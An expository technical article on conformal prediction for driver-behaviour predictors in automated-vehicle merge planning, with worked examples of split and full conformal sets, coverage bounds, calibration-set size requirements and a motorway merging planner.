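# Conformal prediction for models of human drivers in autonomous-vehicle planning

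## Predicting human drivers and what a coverage guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that replaces a model's single forecast with a set of possible outcomes, sized to contain the true outcome at a rate the user chooses, such as 90% of the time. It works with any model but requires recorded cases that were not used to train the model. Since about 2020, engineers have applied it to automated vehicles, which share the road with people whose next moves are uncertain. These vehicles use a driver predictor, a learned model that forecasts what a human-driven vehicle will do based on observed traffic, and a planner, the software that chooses the automated vehicle's own trajectory. If the predictor provides only a single forecast, the planner has no indication of how far off that forecast may be.

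### A merge, from observation to plan

Suppose an automated vehicle on a ramp has to join a motorway lane while a human-driven car approaches in that lane. *Safe Merging in Mixed Traffic with Confidence* (Bang, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2024) gives this problem a simple form. The automated vehicle receives its own position and speed, along with those of the approaching car and the cars directly ahead of and behind that car. A predictor uses these to estimate when the approaching car will reach each of several candidate merge points. The planner then looks for the earliest merge that keeps a minimum time headway, meaning that the two vehicles must arrive at the merge point more than a fixed number of seconds apart.

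An invented example shows the effect of a wrong forecast. Suppose the required headway is 1.5 seconds and the predictor forecasts that the human driver will reach the merge point in 6.0 seconds. The planner may then merge before 4.5 seconds or after 7.5. If the ramp is too long for the vehicle to arrive before 4.5 seconds, the planner picks 7.6 seconds, behind the driver. Now suppose the driver sees the vehicle on the ramp, slows to make room, and arrives at 7.0 seconds. The headway is then 0.6 seconds, which at 25 metres per second is 15 metres from front bumper to front bumper, or roughly 10 metres of clear road. If the driver slows a little more and arrives at 7.6 seconds, both vehicles reach the merge point at the same time. The planner made no error in either case, because its plan satisfied every constraint given the forecast.

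If the predictor had supplied an interval of arrival times, such as 5.0 to 7.2 seconds, the planner could have kept its 1.5-second margin from both ends and merged after 8.7 seconds. This would have delayed the merge by about a second and protected against every arrival inside the interval. The strength of that protection depends on how often drivers arrive outside the interval.

### Car-following formulas and learned predictors

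The older way to forecast a driver is a car-following model, a formula for how a driver adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead. The most cited is the intelligent driver model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, write it as

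$$\dot v/a \;=\; 1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2,\qquad s^* = s_0+\max\{0,\; vT+v\,\Delta v/(2\sqrt{ab})\}$$

where $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle in front, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing and $s^*$ the gap the driver wants. There are six parameters: the desired speed $v_0$, the minimum gap $s_0$, the desired time headway $T$, the maximum acceleration $a$, the comfortable deceleration $b$, and an exponent $\delta$ (Treiber and colleagues used 4) that governs how acceleration fades near the desired speed. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car accelerates towards $v_0$. With $s_0$ at 2 metres and $T$ at 1.5 seconds, a driver doing 25 metres per second behind a car of equal speed wants a gap of 39.5 metres. If the actual gap is half that, the last term equals 4 and the formula has the driver braking at more than three times $a$.

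Because a fixed formula has a known structure, an engineer can fit its parameters, work out how uncertain they are and prove things about the resulting controller. Bang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but add that the proof may fail in practice if people drive differently from the formula. Zhou and colleagues give good reasons to think they do. The basic model is deterministic, so it always produces the same acceleration in the same situation, and it leaves out reaction time and errors in judging distance. In experiments with platoons of cars, a disturbance grows by less and less as it passes back along the line, whereas in the model it grows by more and more. Versions with added randomness correct this mismatch. The basic formula also handles merging and lane changes poorly, which is a problem for the case considered here.

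A subtler problem with using the model in place of human drivers is that its desired-gap term prevents collisions as long as braking stays within physical limits. A planner tested against it therefore encounters only drivers who brake in time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that neither this model nor any other safe car-following model is suitable for evaluating driving safety.

Learned predictors replace the formula with a flexible function fitted to recorded traffic. A recurrent network processes a trajectory one time step at a time and summarises the steps so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a network predicts several steps ahead by forecasting the next position, treating that forecast as an observation, and forecasting again. Errors in early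 steps therefore feed into later ones. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control what the hidden state keeps. Even so, *FoSS* (2026) notes that recurrent predictors often have trouble with long sequences, because the training signal from distant steps shrinks towards zero.

Transformers use attention to relate all the steps of a sequence to one another directly. *Mind the Noise* (2026) reports that transformers are more accurate than recurrent networks. However, their computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Many current predictors output several trajectories for each vehicle, each with a score. For the approaching car in the merge, these might be "holds speed, 0.6", "slows, 0.3" and "changes lane, 0.1".

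### Why a confidence score is no guarantee

A planner can't reliably treat that 0.6 as a frequency, partly because of the training data. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) points out that a recording usually contains only one future per scene. It shows whether the driver slowed that time, but not what the same driver would have done on other occasions. Models trained on such data often predict near-duplicate trajectories with almost equal scores.

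The scores may still be right, and this can be checked. If a predictor assigns 90% confidence to a region around a trajectory, the true future should fall inside that region 90% of the time across many cases. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review of the field, found that most researchers rarely make this check. In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) call quantifying uncertainty an open problem and offer a network that estimates its own uncertainty in a single pass. They report reliable estimates on two public driving datasets. This is useful evidence about those datasets, but the estimates depend on probability distributions that the designers chose in advance, and no theorem bounds the error if they chose poorly.

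The most common choice is the Gaussian, or bell curve, but there is direct evidence against it for vehicles. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examined the errors of several predictors on three recorded-traffic datasets, ApolloScape, nuScenes and NGSIM. The errors fell into two modes, a low-risk mode with small errors and a high-risk mode with large ones. The high-risk share ranged from 5.9% to 42.3% depending on the predictor and the dataset, and errors could switch between modes within a scene.

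If 80% of forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of half a metre and the other 20% have a standard deviation of 3 metres, the pooled standard deviation is about 1.4 metres. A Gaussian with that standard deviation puts 99% of errors within 3.6 metres, but about 4.5% of errors actually fall outside that range, more than four times the expected 1%. Practically all of these misses come from the 20% with the larger spread, because the pooled Gaussian is too narrow for those forecasts, even though it is wider than the other 80% need.

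### Sets, coverage and exchangeability

Conformal prediction leaves the predictor as it is and measures its errors on fresh recordings. The output is a *prediction set*, such as an interval of arrival times or a region of positions. *Coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true outcome. The user picks a *miscoverage rate* ε, the allowed probability of a miss, and the procedure delivers

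$$P(\text{true outcome lies in the prediction set}) \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon .$$

With ε at 0.1, the target coverage is 90%. A *calibration set* of *n* recorded cases not used in training determines the size of the prediction set. For each case, the engineer computes a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly the prediction fits what happened. In the merge, the score could be the difference in seconds between predicted and actual arrival.

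Coverage alone is easy to achieve. An interval from zero seconds to an hour would contain nearly every arrival time, but it would keep the automated vehicle waiting on the ramp. A poor predictor can therefore have valid sets, but they will be very large. A better predictor produces smaller sets at the same coverage.

The inequality requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. It doesn't require the errors to follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. If 200 recorded merges and tomorrow's merge are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to hold any rank among the 201, from smallest to largest. The proof uses only this symmetry. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but traffic data may not be. Bang and colleagues concede that a truck may not be exchangeable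 with a passenger car, and suggest adding the vehicle type to the data where it is available.

The guarantee no longer applies as stated under *distribution shift*, when the calibration data and the cases met in use follow different distributions. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, mention shifts caused by calibrating on simulator data, unfamiliar traffic scenarios and changes in the weather. The automated vehicle can also cause a shift, as Binny and Dixit (2025) describe in *Who Moved My Distribution?* Engineers record how other road users behave around a vehicle whose planner ignores uncertainty, compute prediction sets from those recordings, and then deploy a more cautious planner that uses the sets. Other road users respond to the new caution, so the recordings describe interactions that no longer take place.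 We will usually call this *interaction-driven shift*.

Even with no shift, the 90% is an average. Lindemann and colleagues explain in their survey that the basic guarantee holds on average over runs of a system and gives no assurance about an individual run. The driver now approaching the ramp may belong to a group for whom the sets fail far more often than one time in ten.

### Covered, avoided, unharmed

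Three claims about the merge are easy to confuse: that the driver arrives within the predicted interval, that the planned merge keeps its headway for every arrival time in that interval, and that nobody gets hurt.

Coverage concerns only whether the driver's arrival falls within the predicted interval. It is a statistical property of the predictor and the data, so it would hold even if the automated vehicle were parked. Before the vehicle moves, the planner can compute whether its plan avoids the interval, but sometimes no plan does. Lindemann and colleagues observed in their 2023 paper that prediction regions far in the future can grow so large that no admissible plan remains. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem when it makes a robot stop moving.

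If the driver's arrival lies in the interval and the plan avoids the interval, the two vehicles keep their distance, so the coverage guarantee becomes a safety guarantee for the encounter. This holds only if the automated vehicle follows its plan and has correct information about the other cars. The 2023 planner of Lindemann and colleagues also requires that the vehicle's own actions not change the distribution of the others' trajectories. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively near pedestrians, and they tested the planner on simulated pedestrians at an intersection, with no human drivers. The requirement clearly fails when a driver slows down to let someone in, as in the merge above.

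A journey also contains many encounters. If the prediction intervals for twenty merges each had 90% coverage, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty contained the true outcome would be about 12%.

Most of the misses in that figure would not be crashes, because only a driver who arrives much later than predicted poses a danger. Suppose the planner has chosen to merge at 8.8 seconds, behind a driver predicted to arrive between 5.0 and 7.2 seconds. Arrivals at 4.0 and 7.5 seconds would both be misses, but the first would only make the gap larger, and the second would reduce the headway from the required 1.5 seconds to 1.3.

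Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) encountered this distinction in motorway data in *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*. They took more than 140,000 three-second driving segments from the US-101 recordings in NGSIM, reduced them to 17 typical manoeuvres, and trained a network to mark which manoeuvres were possible in a given situation. They then lowered the network's thresholds until it accepted every manoeuvre in a held-out set of recordings, a step they call post-bloating. With 63,786 held-out recordings, drivers performed a manoeuvre the network had ruled out in 0.016% of new cases. For one neighbouring car, watched in back-to-back three-second windows, that is about one such manoeuvre in five hours of driving.

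Chen and colleagues judged this rate still too high for real self-driving, comparing it with one death per 100 million miles for human drivers. They also wrote that an unpredicted manoeuvre need not lead to an accident, let alone a fatal one, and that the relation between prediction errors and crashes needed further research. They tested their controller only in simulation, so the study could not establish that relation. Without it, a coverage rate cannot be converted into a crash rate. When the conditions above hold, the coverage rate gives an upper limit on how often the encounter goes wrong, and the true frequency may be far lower.

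### From a 2005 book to vehicle planners

The standard source for conformal prediction is *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer. The method reached robot and vehicle planning about fifteen years later. Chen and colleagues tested conformal regression as one of three ways to adjust their network and found that all three performed similarly. They put conformal regression in the supplement because post-bloating was easier to implement and gave a stronger bound. By the end of 2022, conformal prediction was appearing in the titles of planning papers, such as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022).

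A 2025 survey by Lindemann and colleagues in *IEEE Control Systems* shows how far the field has spread since. It covers checks on single learned components, the design of controllers with probabilistic safety guarantees, the verification of whole systems before use, and monitors that predict failures while a system runs. Forecasting what other road users will do is one of several applications. The method is attractive for much the same reasons in each case. It needs no assumptions about the inner workings of the learned model, and it is fast enough to run in real time.

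More recent work has begun to change what the guarantee covers. Earlier planners calibrated the error in the other vehicle's predicted position, but *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates the clearance that the selected plan achieves.

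## How split and full conformal prediction build the sets

Split and full conformal prediction, the two standard forms, both get their coverage guarantee from ranking a predictor's errors. Split conformal prediction trains the driver predictor once and ranks its errors on recordings kept out of training. Full conformal prediction uses every recording for both training and ranking, but it has to retrain the predictor for each candidate outcome. Planners that rely on neural networks use the split form, mostly to avoid this retraining.

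### The split procedure

In the merge, let $x$ be the observed traffic and $y$ be the time when the human driver reaches the merge point.

1. Divide the recorded merges into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ cases, and train the predictor $f$ on the training set alone.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each calibration case, such as the absolute error $S_i = |y_i - f(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the scores and take the one of rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold $\hat q$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, set $\hat q = \infty$.
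4. For a new merge, return every arrival time that would score no higher than $\hat q$. With the absolute error, this is the interval $f(x) \pm \hat q$.

Suppose the engineer has ten calibration merges and wants 80% coverage, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The sorted errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 seconds. The required rank is ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, so $\hat q$ is the ninth-smallest error, 1.2 seconds. If the predictor forecasts an arrival at 6.0 seconds, the prediction set runs from 4.8 to 7.2 seconds.

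The ten scores divide the line into eleven gaps, and the next error is equally likely to land in any of them. Nine of the gaps lie below the ninth score, which gives 82% coverage. Only eight lie below the eighth score, which gives 73%, even though eight of the ten errors are no larger than it. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe this correction from the eighth score to the ninth as a stricter limit on misses in the calibration data. The engineer takes the smallest threshold at which the share of misses is at most $\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)/n$. In the example this limit is 0.12 instead of 0.2, so it allows one miss among the ten cases instead of two.

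### Choosing the score

The guarantee holds for any score function, but the score determines the shape and size of the sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider it the most important choice in practice. Using the absolute error as the score gives every merge an interval of the same width. If arrivals are easy to predict on an open road and hard to predict in a queue, the open-road intervals are wider than necessary.

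One remedy is to train a second model, $\hat\sigma(x)$, that estimates how large the error usually is in a given situation. The score becomes $|y - f(x)|/\hat\sigma(x)$ and the interval becomes $f(x) \pm \hat q\,\hat\sigma(x)$. If $\hat q$ is 2 and the second model outputs 0.3 seconds for the open road and 0.9 for the queue, the intervals extend 0.6 and 1.8 seconds on either side of the forecast. Errors in the second model don't harm the average coverage, because calibration adjusts $\hat q$ to compensate for them overall.

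*Conformalised quantile regression* suits a predictor that already outputs a lower and an upper limit. The score is the distance from the true outcome to the nearer limit, counted as negative when the outcome lies between the limits. Calibration then moves both limits outwards by $\hat q$, or inwards if $\hat q$ is negative. The resulting interval need not be symmetric around a central forecast, which helps if drivers are more often late than early.

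Nonconformity scores also work for predictors that output a list of possible futures. For the approaching driver in the previous section, the predictor gave probabilities of 0.6 to "holds speed", 0.3 to "slows" and 0.1 to "changes lane". The nonconformity score can be the negative of the probability that the predictor gave to what the driver actually did. If calibration produces a threshold of −0.2, the prediction set contains every future with a probability of at least 0.2, so it includes "holds speed" and "slows" but not "changes lane". The 0.6 does not have to be a true frequency, because the cut-off of 0.2 reflects how often drivers in the calibration data did something to which the predictor had given a low probability.

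### The rank argument

Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the new merge, which is unknown until the merge happens. The proof of coverage shows that $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Training ends before calibration starts, so the same score function applies to all $n$ calibration cases and the new one. If these $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. If we also assume for now that no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. This is the only step that uses exchangeability.

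The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ calibration scores, whereas the rank also counts the new score. The two comparisons agree, however. If the new score is below $\hat q$, at most $k-1$ calibration scores are smaller, so its rank is at most $k$. If it is above $\hat q$, at least $k$ calibration scores are smaller, and its rank is at least $k+1$. The new outcome therefore lies in the prediction set exactly when its score has rank $k$ or lower, and

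$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil}{n+1}.$$

Rounding up never lowers a number and adds less than 1 to it, so

$$1-\varepsilon \;\le\; P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) \;\le\; 1-\varepsilon+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) proved the upper bound for both the split and full forms in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. For the split form, they write the last term as $2/(n+2)$ because their $n$ counts all the data, half of which they use for calibration. With 1,000 calibration merges and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, coverage lies between 90% and 90.1%.

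Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. In an extreme case, if the score is zero for every outcome, all cases tie, the prediction set contains every outcome, and coverage is 100%. Lei and colleagues point out that breaking ties at random restores the upper bound.

The rank argument does not require the cases to be independent. Suppose the weather stays either wet or dry for a whole week, and the calibration merges and the new merge all take place in that week. Drivers tend to slow down in rain, so a slow driver on Monday is evidence of a wet week and makes a slow driver on Tuesday more likely. If drivers otherwise behave alike from day to day, reordering the merges does not change their joint probability, and the rank argument still holds. It would not hold if the engineer calibrated in a dry week and used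 the sets in a wet one.

Engineers also have to avoid using the calibration cases for any decision about the predictor. If an engineer compares five network designs on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smallest errors, that design will tend to suit those merges better than new ones. Formally, Angelopoulos and colleagues require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable given the training data. Comparing the designs on a third set of recordings avoids the problem.

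### Full conformal prediction

Held-out recordings can't be used to train the predictor, which matters when there are few of them. An engineer with only a hundred merges might want to train on all of them and measure the predictor's errors on the same merges. Lei and colleagues warn that the resulting intervals can have far too little coverage, because a model's errors on its own training cases tend to be smaller than its errors on new cases. A sufficiently flexible network could memorise all hundred arrival times, so its training errors would be zero and its interval for the next driver would be a single point.

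Full conformal prediction removes this difference by including the new case in training as well. The new arrival time is unknown, so the procedure tries each candidate $y$. For each one, it adds the new observation $x_{n+1}$ to the data with $y$ as its supposed outcome, trains the predictor on all $n+1$ cases, and uses that predictor to compute the scores $S_1^y, \dots, S_{n+1}^y$. The candidate stays in the prediction set if its score, $S_{n+1}^y$, is no larger than the $k$-th smallest of the other $n$, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$ as before. Here $n$ counts all the recorded cases, since none are set aside.

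This amounts to a statistical test of each candidate. Angelopoulos and colleagues define its p-value as

$$p^y = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i^y \ge S_{n+1}^y\}}{n+1},$$

where # means "the number of". This is the share of the $n+1$ cases, including the new one, that fit at least as badly as the candidate. The prediction set consists of all candidates for which $p^y$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. With 99 recorded merges and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, a candidate whose error is exceeded by only four others has a p-value of 0.05, so it drops out.

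The coverage proof depends only on the fit in which the candidate equals the true arrival time. In that fit, all $n+1$ training cases are real and the predictor is trained on the new case in the same way as on the others, so their scores are exchangeable and the rank argument applies. The fits with false candidates affect the set's size but not its coverage.

Full conformal prediction requires a training method that gives the same predictor whatever the order of the cases. A method that gave more weight to later cases would treat the new merge differently from the old ones if the new merge always came last. Split conformal prediction does not have this requirement, because the predictor is already fixed before calibration.

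### Four arrival times

A small example illustrates both procedures. Four drivers reached a merge point after 4, 5, 6 and 7 seconds. The predictor always forecasts the mean of its training cases, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2.

In full conformal prediction, $n$ is 4 and the required rank is ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4. The set therefore excludes a candidate only if its error is larger than each of the other four.

| Candidate (s) | Mean of all five (s) | Candidate's error (s) | Largest other error (s) | In the set? |
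|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 | no |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | yes |
| 8 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 9 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | no |

For a candidate $y$ above 7 seconds, the mean of all five times is $(22+y)/5$, so the candidate's error is $(4y-22)/5$. The largest of the other errors is $(y+2)/5$, for the driver who took 4 seconds. The candidate stays in the set if $4y - 22 \le y + 2$, which gives $y \le 8$. The same calculation at the lower end gives $y \ge 3$, so the prediction set is [3, 8].

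A candidate time of exactly 3 or 8 seconds ties with one of the recorded drivers. The rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues keeps these two values, while the rule of Lei and colleagues drops them and so gives the same interval without its end points. The naive method, which trains on the four times and uses their own errors, gives a mean of 5.5, a largest error of 1.5 and the interval [4, 7]. This interval is two seconds shorter than the full conformal set, but it has no coverage guarantee.

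Now suppose the engineer uses the split form, training on the drivers who took 4 and 6 seconds and calibrating on the other two. The predictor forecasts 5 seconds, and the calibration scores are 0 and 2. The required rank is ⌈3 × 0.8⌉ = ⌈2.4⌉ = 3, but there are only two scores, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible arrival time.

The split form does produce an interval at a lower coverage target. At $\varepsilon = 1/3$, the required rank is 2, the threshold is 2 seconds and the set is [3, 7]. If the engineer had trained on 5 and 7 and calibrated on 4 and 6, the set would have been [4, 8]. The result depends on how the data are randomly divided, and with so few cases the effect is large.

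Lei and colleagues considered combining several splits to reduce this randomness. If an engineer makes $N$ splits, runs each at a miscoverage rate of $\varepsilon/N$ and keeps only the outcomes that lie in all $N$ intervals, the coverage is still at least $1-\varepsilon$. But each interval must be wider to meet its stricter target. They proved that under fairly general conditions, with enough data, the combined interval is wider than the interval from a single split, so they recommend using just one.

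### Why planners with neural networks use the split form

In the four-driver example, refitting the predictor only means recalculating a mean, but a neural network has to be trained again. Suppose training takes one hour and the engineer tries arrival times from 0 to 20 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. The 201 training runs for the first interval would take more than eight days, which is far too slow to use during a merge. The next car would require another eight days, because the network would have to train on that car's observations.

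Predicting positions involves more candidates than predicting arrival times. A 50-by-50-metre area divided into half-metre squares contains 10,000 candidate positions, so a trajectory of ten positions has $10{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{40}$, candidates.

Some simple models have shortcuts. Lei and colleagues mention an updating formula for linear regression that avoids solving the whole problem again for each candidate outcome. They called efficient full conformal prediction in high-dimensional settings an open problem for more sophisticated methods, including the lasso, a form of linear regression that selects which inputs to use. The book by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes later shortcuts for the lasso and a general approach that tries only a limited grid of outcomes, but neither removes the need to retrain a trajectory network.

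In split conformal prediction, the engineer trains the network once, before the vehicle is on the road, then runs it on the calibration cases, sorts the scores and stores the threshold. While driving, the vehicle needs one forecast from the network and the stored threshold. For their 2023 planner, Lindemann and colleagues trained an LSTM on one part of the recorded trajectories and calibrated it on the other, using the distance between predicted and actual position as the score. They also added a score of infinity to the end of the sorted list, so that the usual rank rule gives an unbounded region when there are too few calibration cases.

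The split form saves computing time but uses data less efficiently. Vovk (2012) noted in *Cross-conformal predictors* that it typically gives larger sets than the full form. As a compromise, he proposed dividing the data into several parts and holding out each in turn, so that every case is used for calibration and the predictor still trains on 80% or 90% of the data each time. His tests on a dataset of spam emails were encouraging, but the paper had no coverage theorem for this method. A planner that used it would give up the simple guarantee that makes conformal prediction attractive.

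Splitting the data may take little away from training when recordings are plentiful. The two parts don't have to be equal, and Lei and colleagues suggest that a complex model may benefit from training on more than half of the cases. An engineer with 100,000 recorded merges who sets aside 1,000 for calibration loses 1% of the training data. With only four drivers, as in the example above, setting aside half makes a useful interval impossible.

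### How many cases a small ε needs

The threshold is finite only if the required rank does not exceed the number of scores:

$$(n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n+1 \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

This means at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage, 99 for 99%, and 999 for 99.9%. A planner that divides $\varepsilon$ equally among $T$ time steps needs about $T$ times as many.

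With the minimum number of calibration cases, the threshold is the largest score. The width of every interval then depends on a single merge, perhaps one where the driver stopped to let an ambulance through. Having more cases lets the engineer discard the most extreme scores. For example, with 99 cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the sizes of the nine larger scores don't affect it.

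A target of one miss in a million needs 999,999 exchangeable cases. A test vehicle that records 50 merges a day would need almost 55 years to collect them. A fleet of a hundred would need 200 days, during which traffic may change because of the seasons, roadworks or new speed limits. Training the network requires additional recordings.

No other use of the ranks can avoid this requirement. With 99 calibration scores and no ties, the chance that the new score is larger than all of them is exactly 1 in 100. The ranks don't measure how much larger it will be, so no finite threshold can guarantee 99.9% coverage for every distribution. An engineer could assume a mathematical form for the largest errors and extrapolate from the 99 cases, but conformal prediction was meant to avoid that kind of assumption. For a planner, an infinite threshold is the extreme case of the freezing robot problem, since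 no plan can avoid an unbounded region.

### The coverage of one calibration set

The probability in the rank argument is an average over both the new merge and the calibration set, as if an engineer collected a fresh calibration set for every new merge. Binny and Dixit note that in practice there is usually only one dataset, and all later predictions have to rely on it. The relevant coverage is then the coverage achieved with that particular set, called its *calibration-conditional coverage*. It varies between sets because the threshold is high when a set happens to contain many difficult merges and too low when it contains mostly easy ones.

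If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, the spread of this coverage is known exactly. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a new score is at most $s$. Applying $F$ to the calibration scores turns them into $n$ independent numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is $F(\hat q)$, so it is the $k$-th smallest of these $n$ numbers, and it follows a Beta distribution:

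$$\text{coverage} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

A Beta distribution is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$ and its variance is $ab/[(a+b)^2(a+b+1)]$. Here the mean is $k/(n+1)$, the coverage that the rank argument gave. The earlier guarantee is therefore about average coverage over calibration sets, and the Beta distribution also gives how far the coverage for an individual calibration set may be from that average.

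With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rank is ⌈900.9⌉ = 901 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100), which has a mean of about 0.900 and a standard deviation of about 0.009. The following values are for other calibration set sizes, also with a 90% target.

| Calibration cases | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.905 | 0.063 | 0.784 |
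| 100 | 0.901 | 0.030 | 0.848 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.009 | 0.884 |
| 10,000 | 0.900 | 0.003 | 0.895 |

An engineer who aims for 90% coverage with 20 calibration merges has a 7% chance of getting less than 80%. With 1,000 merges, coverage below 80% is practically impossible, but the chance of falling below 90% is still about 48%. The engineer can't tell from this calculation whether a given calibration set leads to coverage above or below the target, and would need a further set of recordings to measure it.

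The shortfall also doesn't average out over a fleet. If a company calibrates once and installs the same threshold in ten thousand vehicles, they all get the same coverage. If that coverage is 88%, the prediction sets would miss the true arrival time in 12% of merges, however many miles the fleet drives.

Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* that average coverage needs only exchangeable cases, whereas the Beta formula needs independent ones. If an engineer takes 1,000 merges from ten long drives, merges from the same drive may share weather and congestion. The true spread in coverage could then be much wider than 0.009, and the average guarantee is also in doubt if the new merge comes from a different drive.

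If independence is reasonable, the engineer can allow for an unlucky calibration set by raising the threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a simple recipe. To obtain coverage of at least $1-\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, run the split procedure with the smaller miscoverage rate

$$\varepsilon - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

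For 1,000 cases, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.061, so the engineer takes the 940th score instead of the 901st. Vovk calls the inequality somewhat crude and also gives an exact version based on the binomial distribution, which is equivalent to using the Beta formula. The exact version requires only the 916th score, which gives shorter intervals. It takes only slightly longer to compute, so there is little reason to use the simple recipe except for a quick estimate.

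The extra confidence further increases the amount of calibration data needed for very small miscoverage rates. With 999,999 calibration cases and a target of one miss in a million, the threshold is the largest score, and the chance that its coverage falls short of the target is $(1-10^{-6})^{999{,}999}$, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires almost three million independent cases.

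## Merging between human drivers on a motorway

The merge in the earlier examples comes from Bang and colleagues, who calibrated a predictor of arrival times on recordings of German drivers and built a planner that uses the resulting intervals. The recordings support the intervals reasonably well. But the researchers tested the planner only in simulation, and its 90% guarantee is not fully justified because the planner picks the merge point after it has the predictions.

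In their setup, the automated vehicle gets its data on nearby cars from roadside equipment, and the model covers only movement along the road. There are ten evenly spaced merge points. The planner chooses a merge point ℓ and a merge time $T$, along a trajectory whose position is a cubic function of time. The headway condition is

$$|T-\tau_n^{\ell}| > \delta \quad \text{for every human driver } n,$$

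where $\tau_n^{\ell}$ is the time when driver $n$ reaches merge point ℓ and δ is the minimum headway.

### A driver model with a hidden state

Bang and colleagues assume that each driver has an internal state $s_n(t)$, which nobody can observe and which stands for things like intent, aggression and attentiveness. It changes from one time step to the next according to

$$s_n(t+1) = \phi\big(s_n(t),\, o_n(t+1),\, w_n(t)\big).$$

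Here $o_n$ contains the positions and speeds of the driver's own car, the cars directly ahead and behind, and the merging vehicle. The term $w_n$ is a random impulse, independent from step to step. The internal state determines how the driver controls the car.

Unlike the intelligent driver model, this one has no formula for φ, so it can't produce a forecast by itself. Its purpose is to specify that starting positions and speeds, initial internal states and random impulses must be exchangeable between drivers.

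The forecasts come from a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. At each time step, the encoder passes the eight numbers in $o_n$ through two layers into an LSTM with a hidden state of six numbers. This hidden state summarizes the driver's history and stands in for the unobservable $s_n$. The decoder has ten output modules, each of which turns the hidden state into an arrival time for one merge point. The layer sizes imply about 1,100 adjustable weights.

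An earlier merging study from the same group, *Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed-Traffic* (2023), used a similar learned summary but predicted the driver's trajectory together with the automated vehicle's actions. The 2024 network receives the automated vehicle's current position and speed but not its plan, so it gives the same forecast for a driver whether the vehicle is about to cut in ahead or drop back.

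### From ten forecasts to a wider headway

Observations arrive every 0.04 seconds, and a driver who is running late at one will almost certainly still be late at the next. Errors within one trajectory are therefore not exchangeable. Bang and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating each time step separately, which only requires different drivers to be exchangeable. The score is again the absolute error in the arrival time, computed for each merge point and time step. With 500 calibration drivers and ε at 0.1, the threshold $C^{\ell}(t)$ is the 451st smallest score. A ten-second approach has 250 time steps and needs 2,500 thresholds, one for each merge point and time step, which take almost no memory.

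If $\mu_n^{\ell}(t)$ is the forecast, the interval is $\mu_n^{\ell}(t) \pm C^{\ell}(t)$, and the planner replaces the headway condition with

$$|\mu_n^{\ell}(t) - T| \;\ge\; \delta + C^{\ell}(t).$$

If the true arrival time lies strictly inside the interval, it differs from the forecast by less than $C^{\ell}(t)$, so it is more than δ seconds from the merge.

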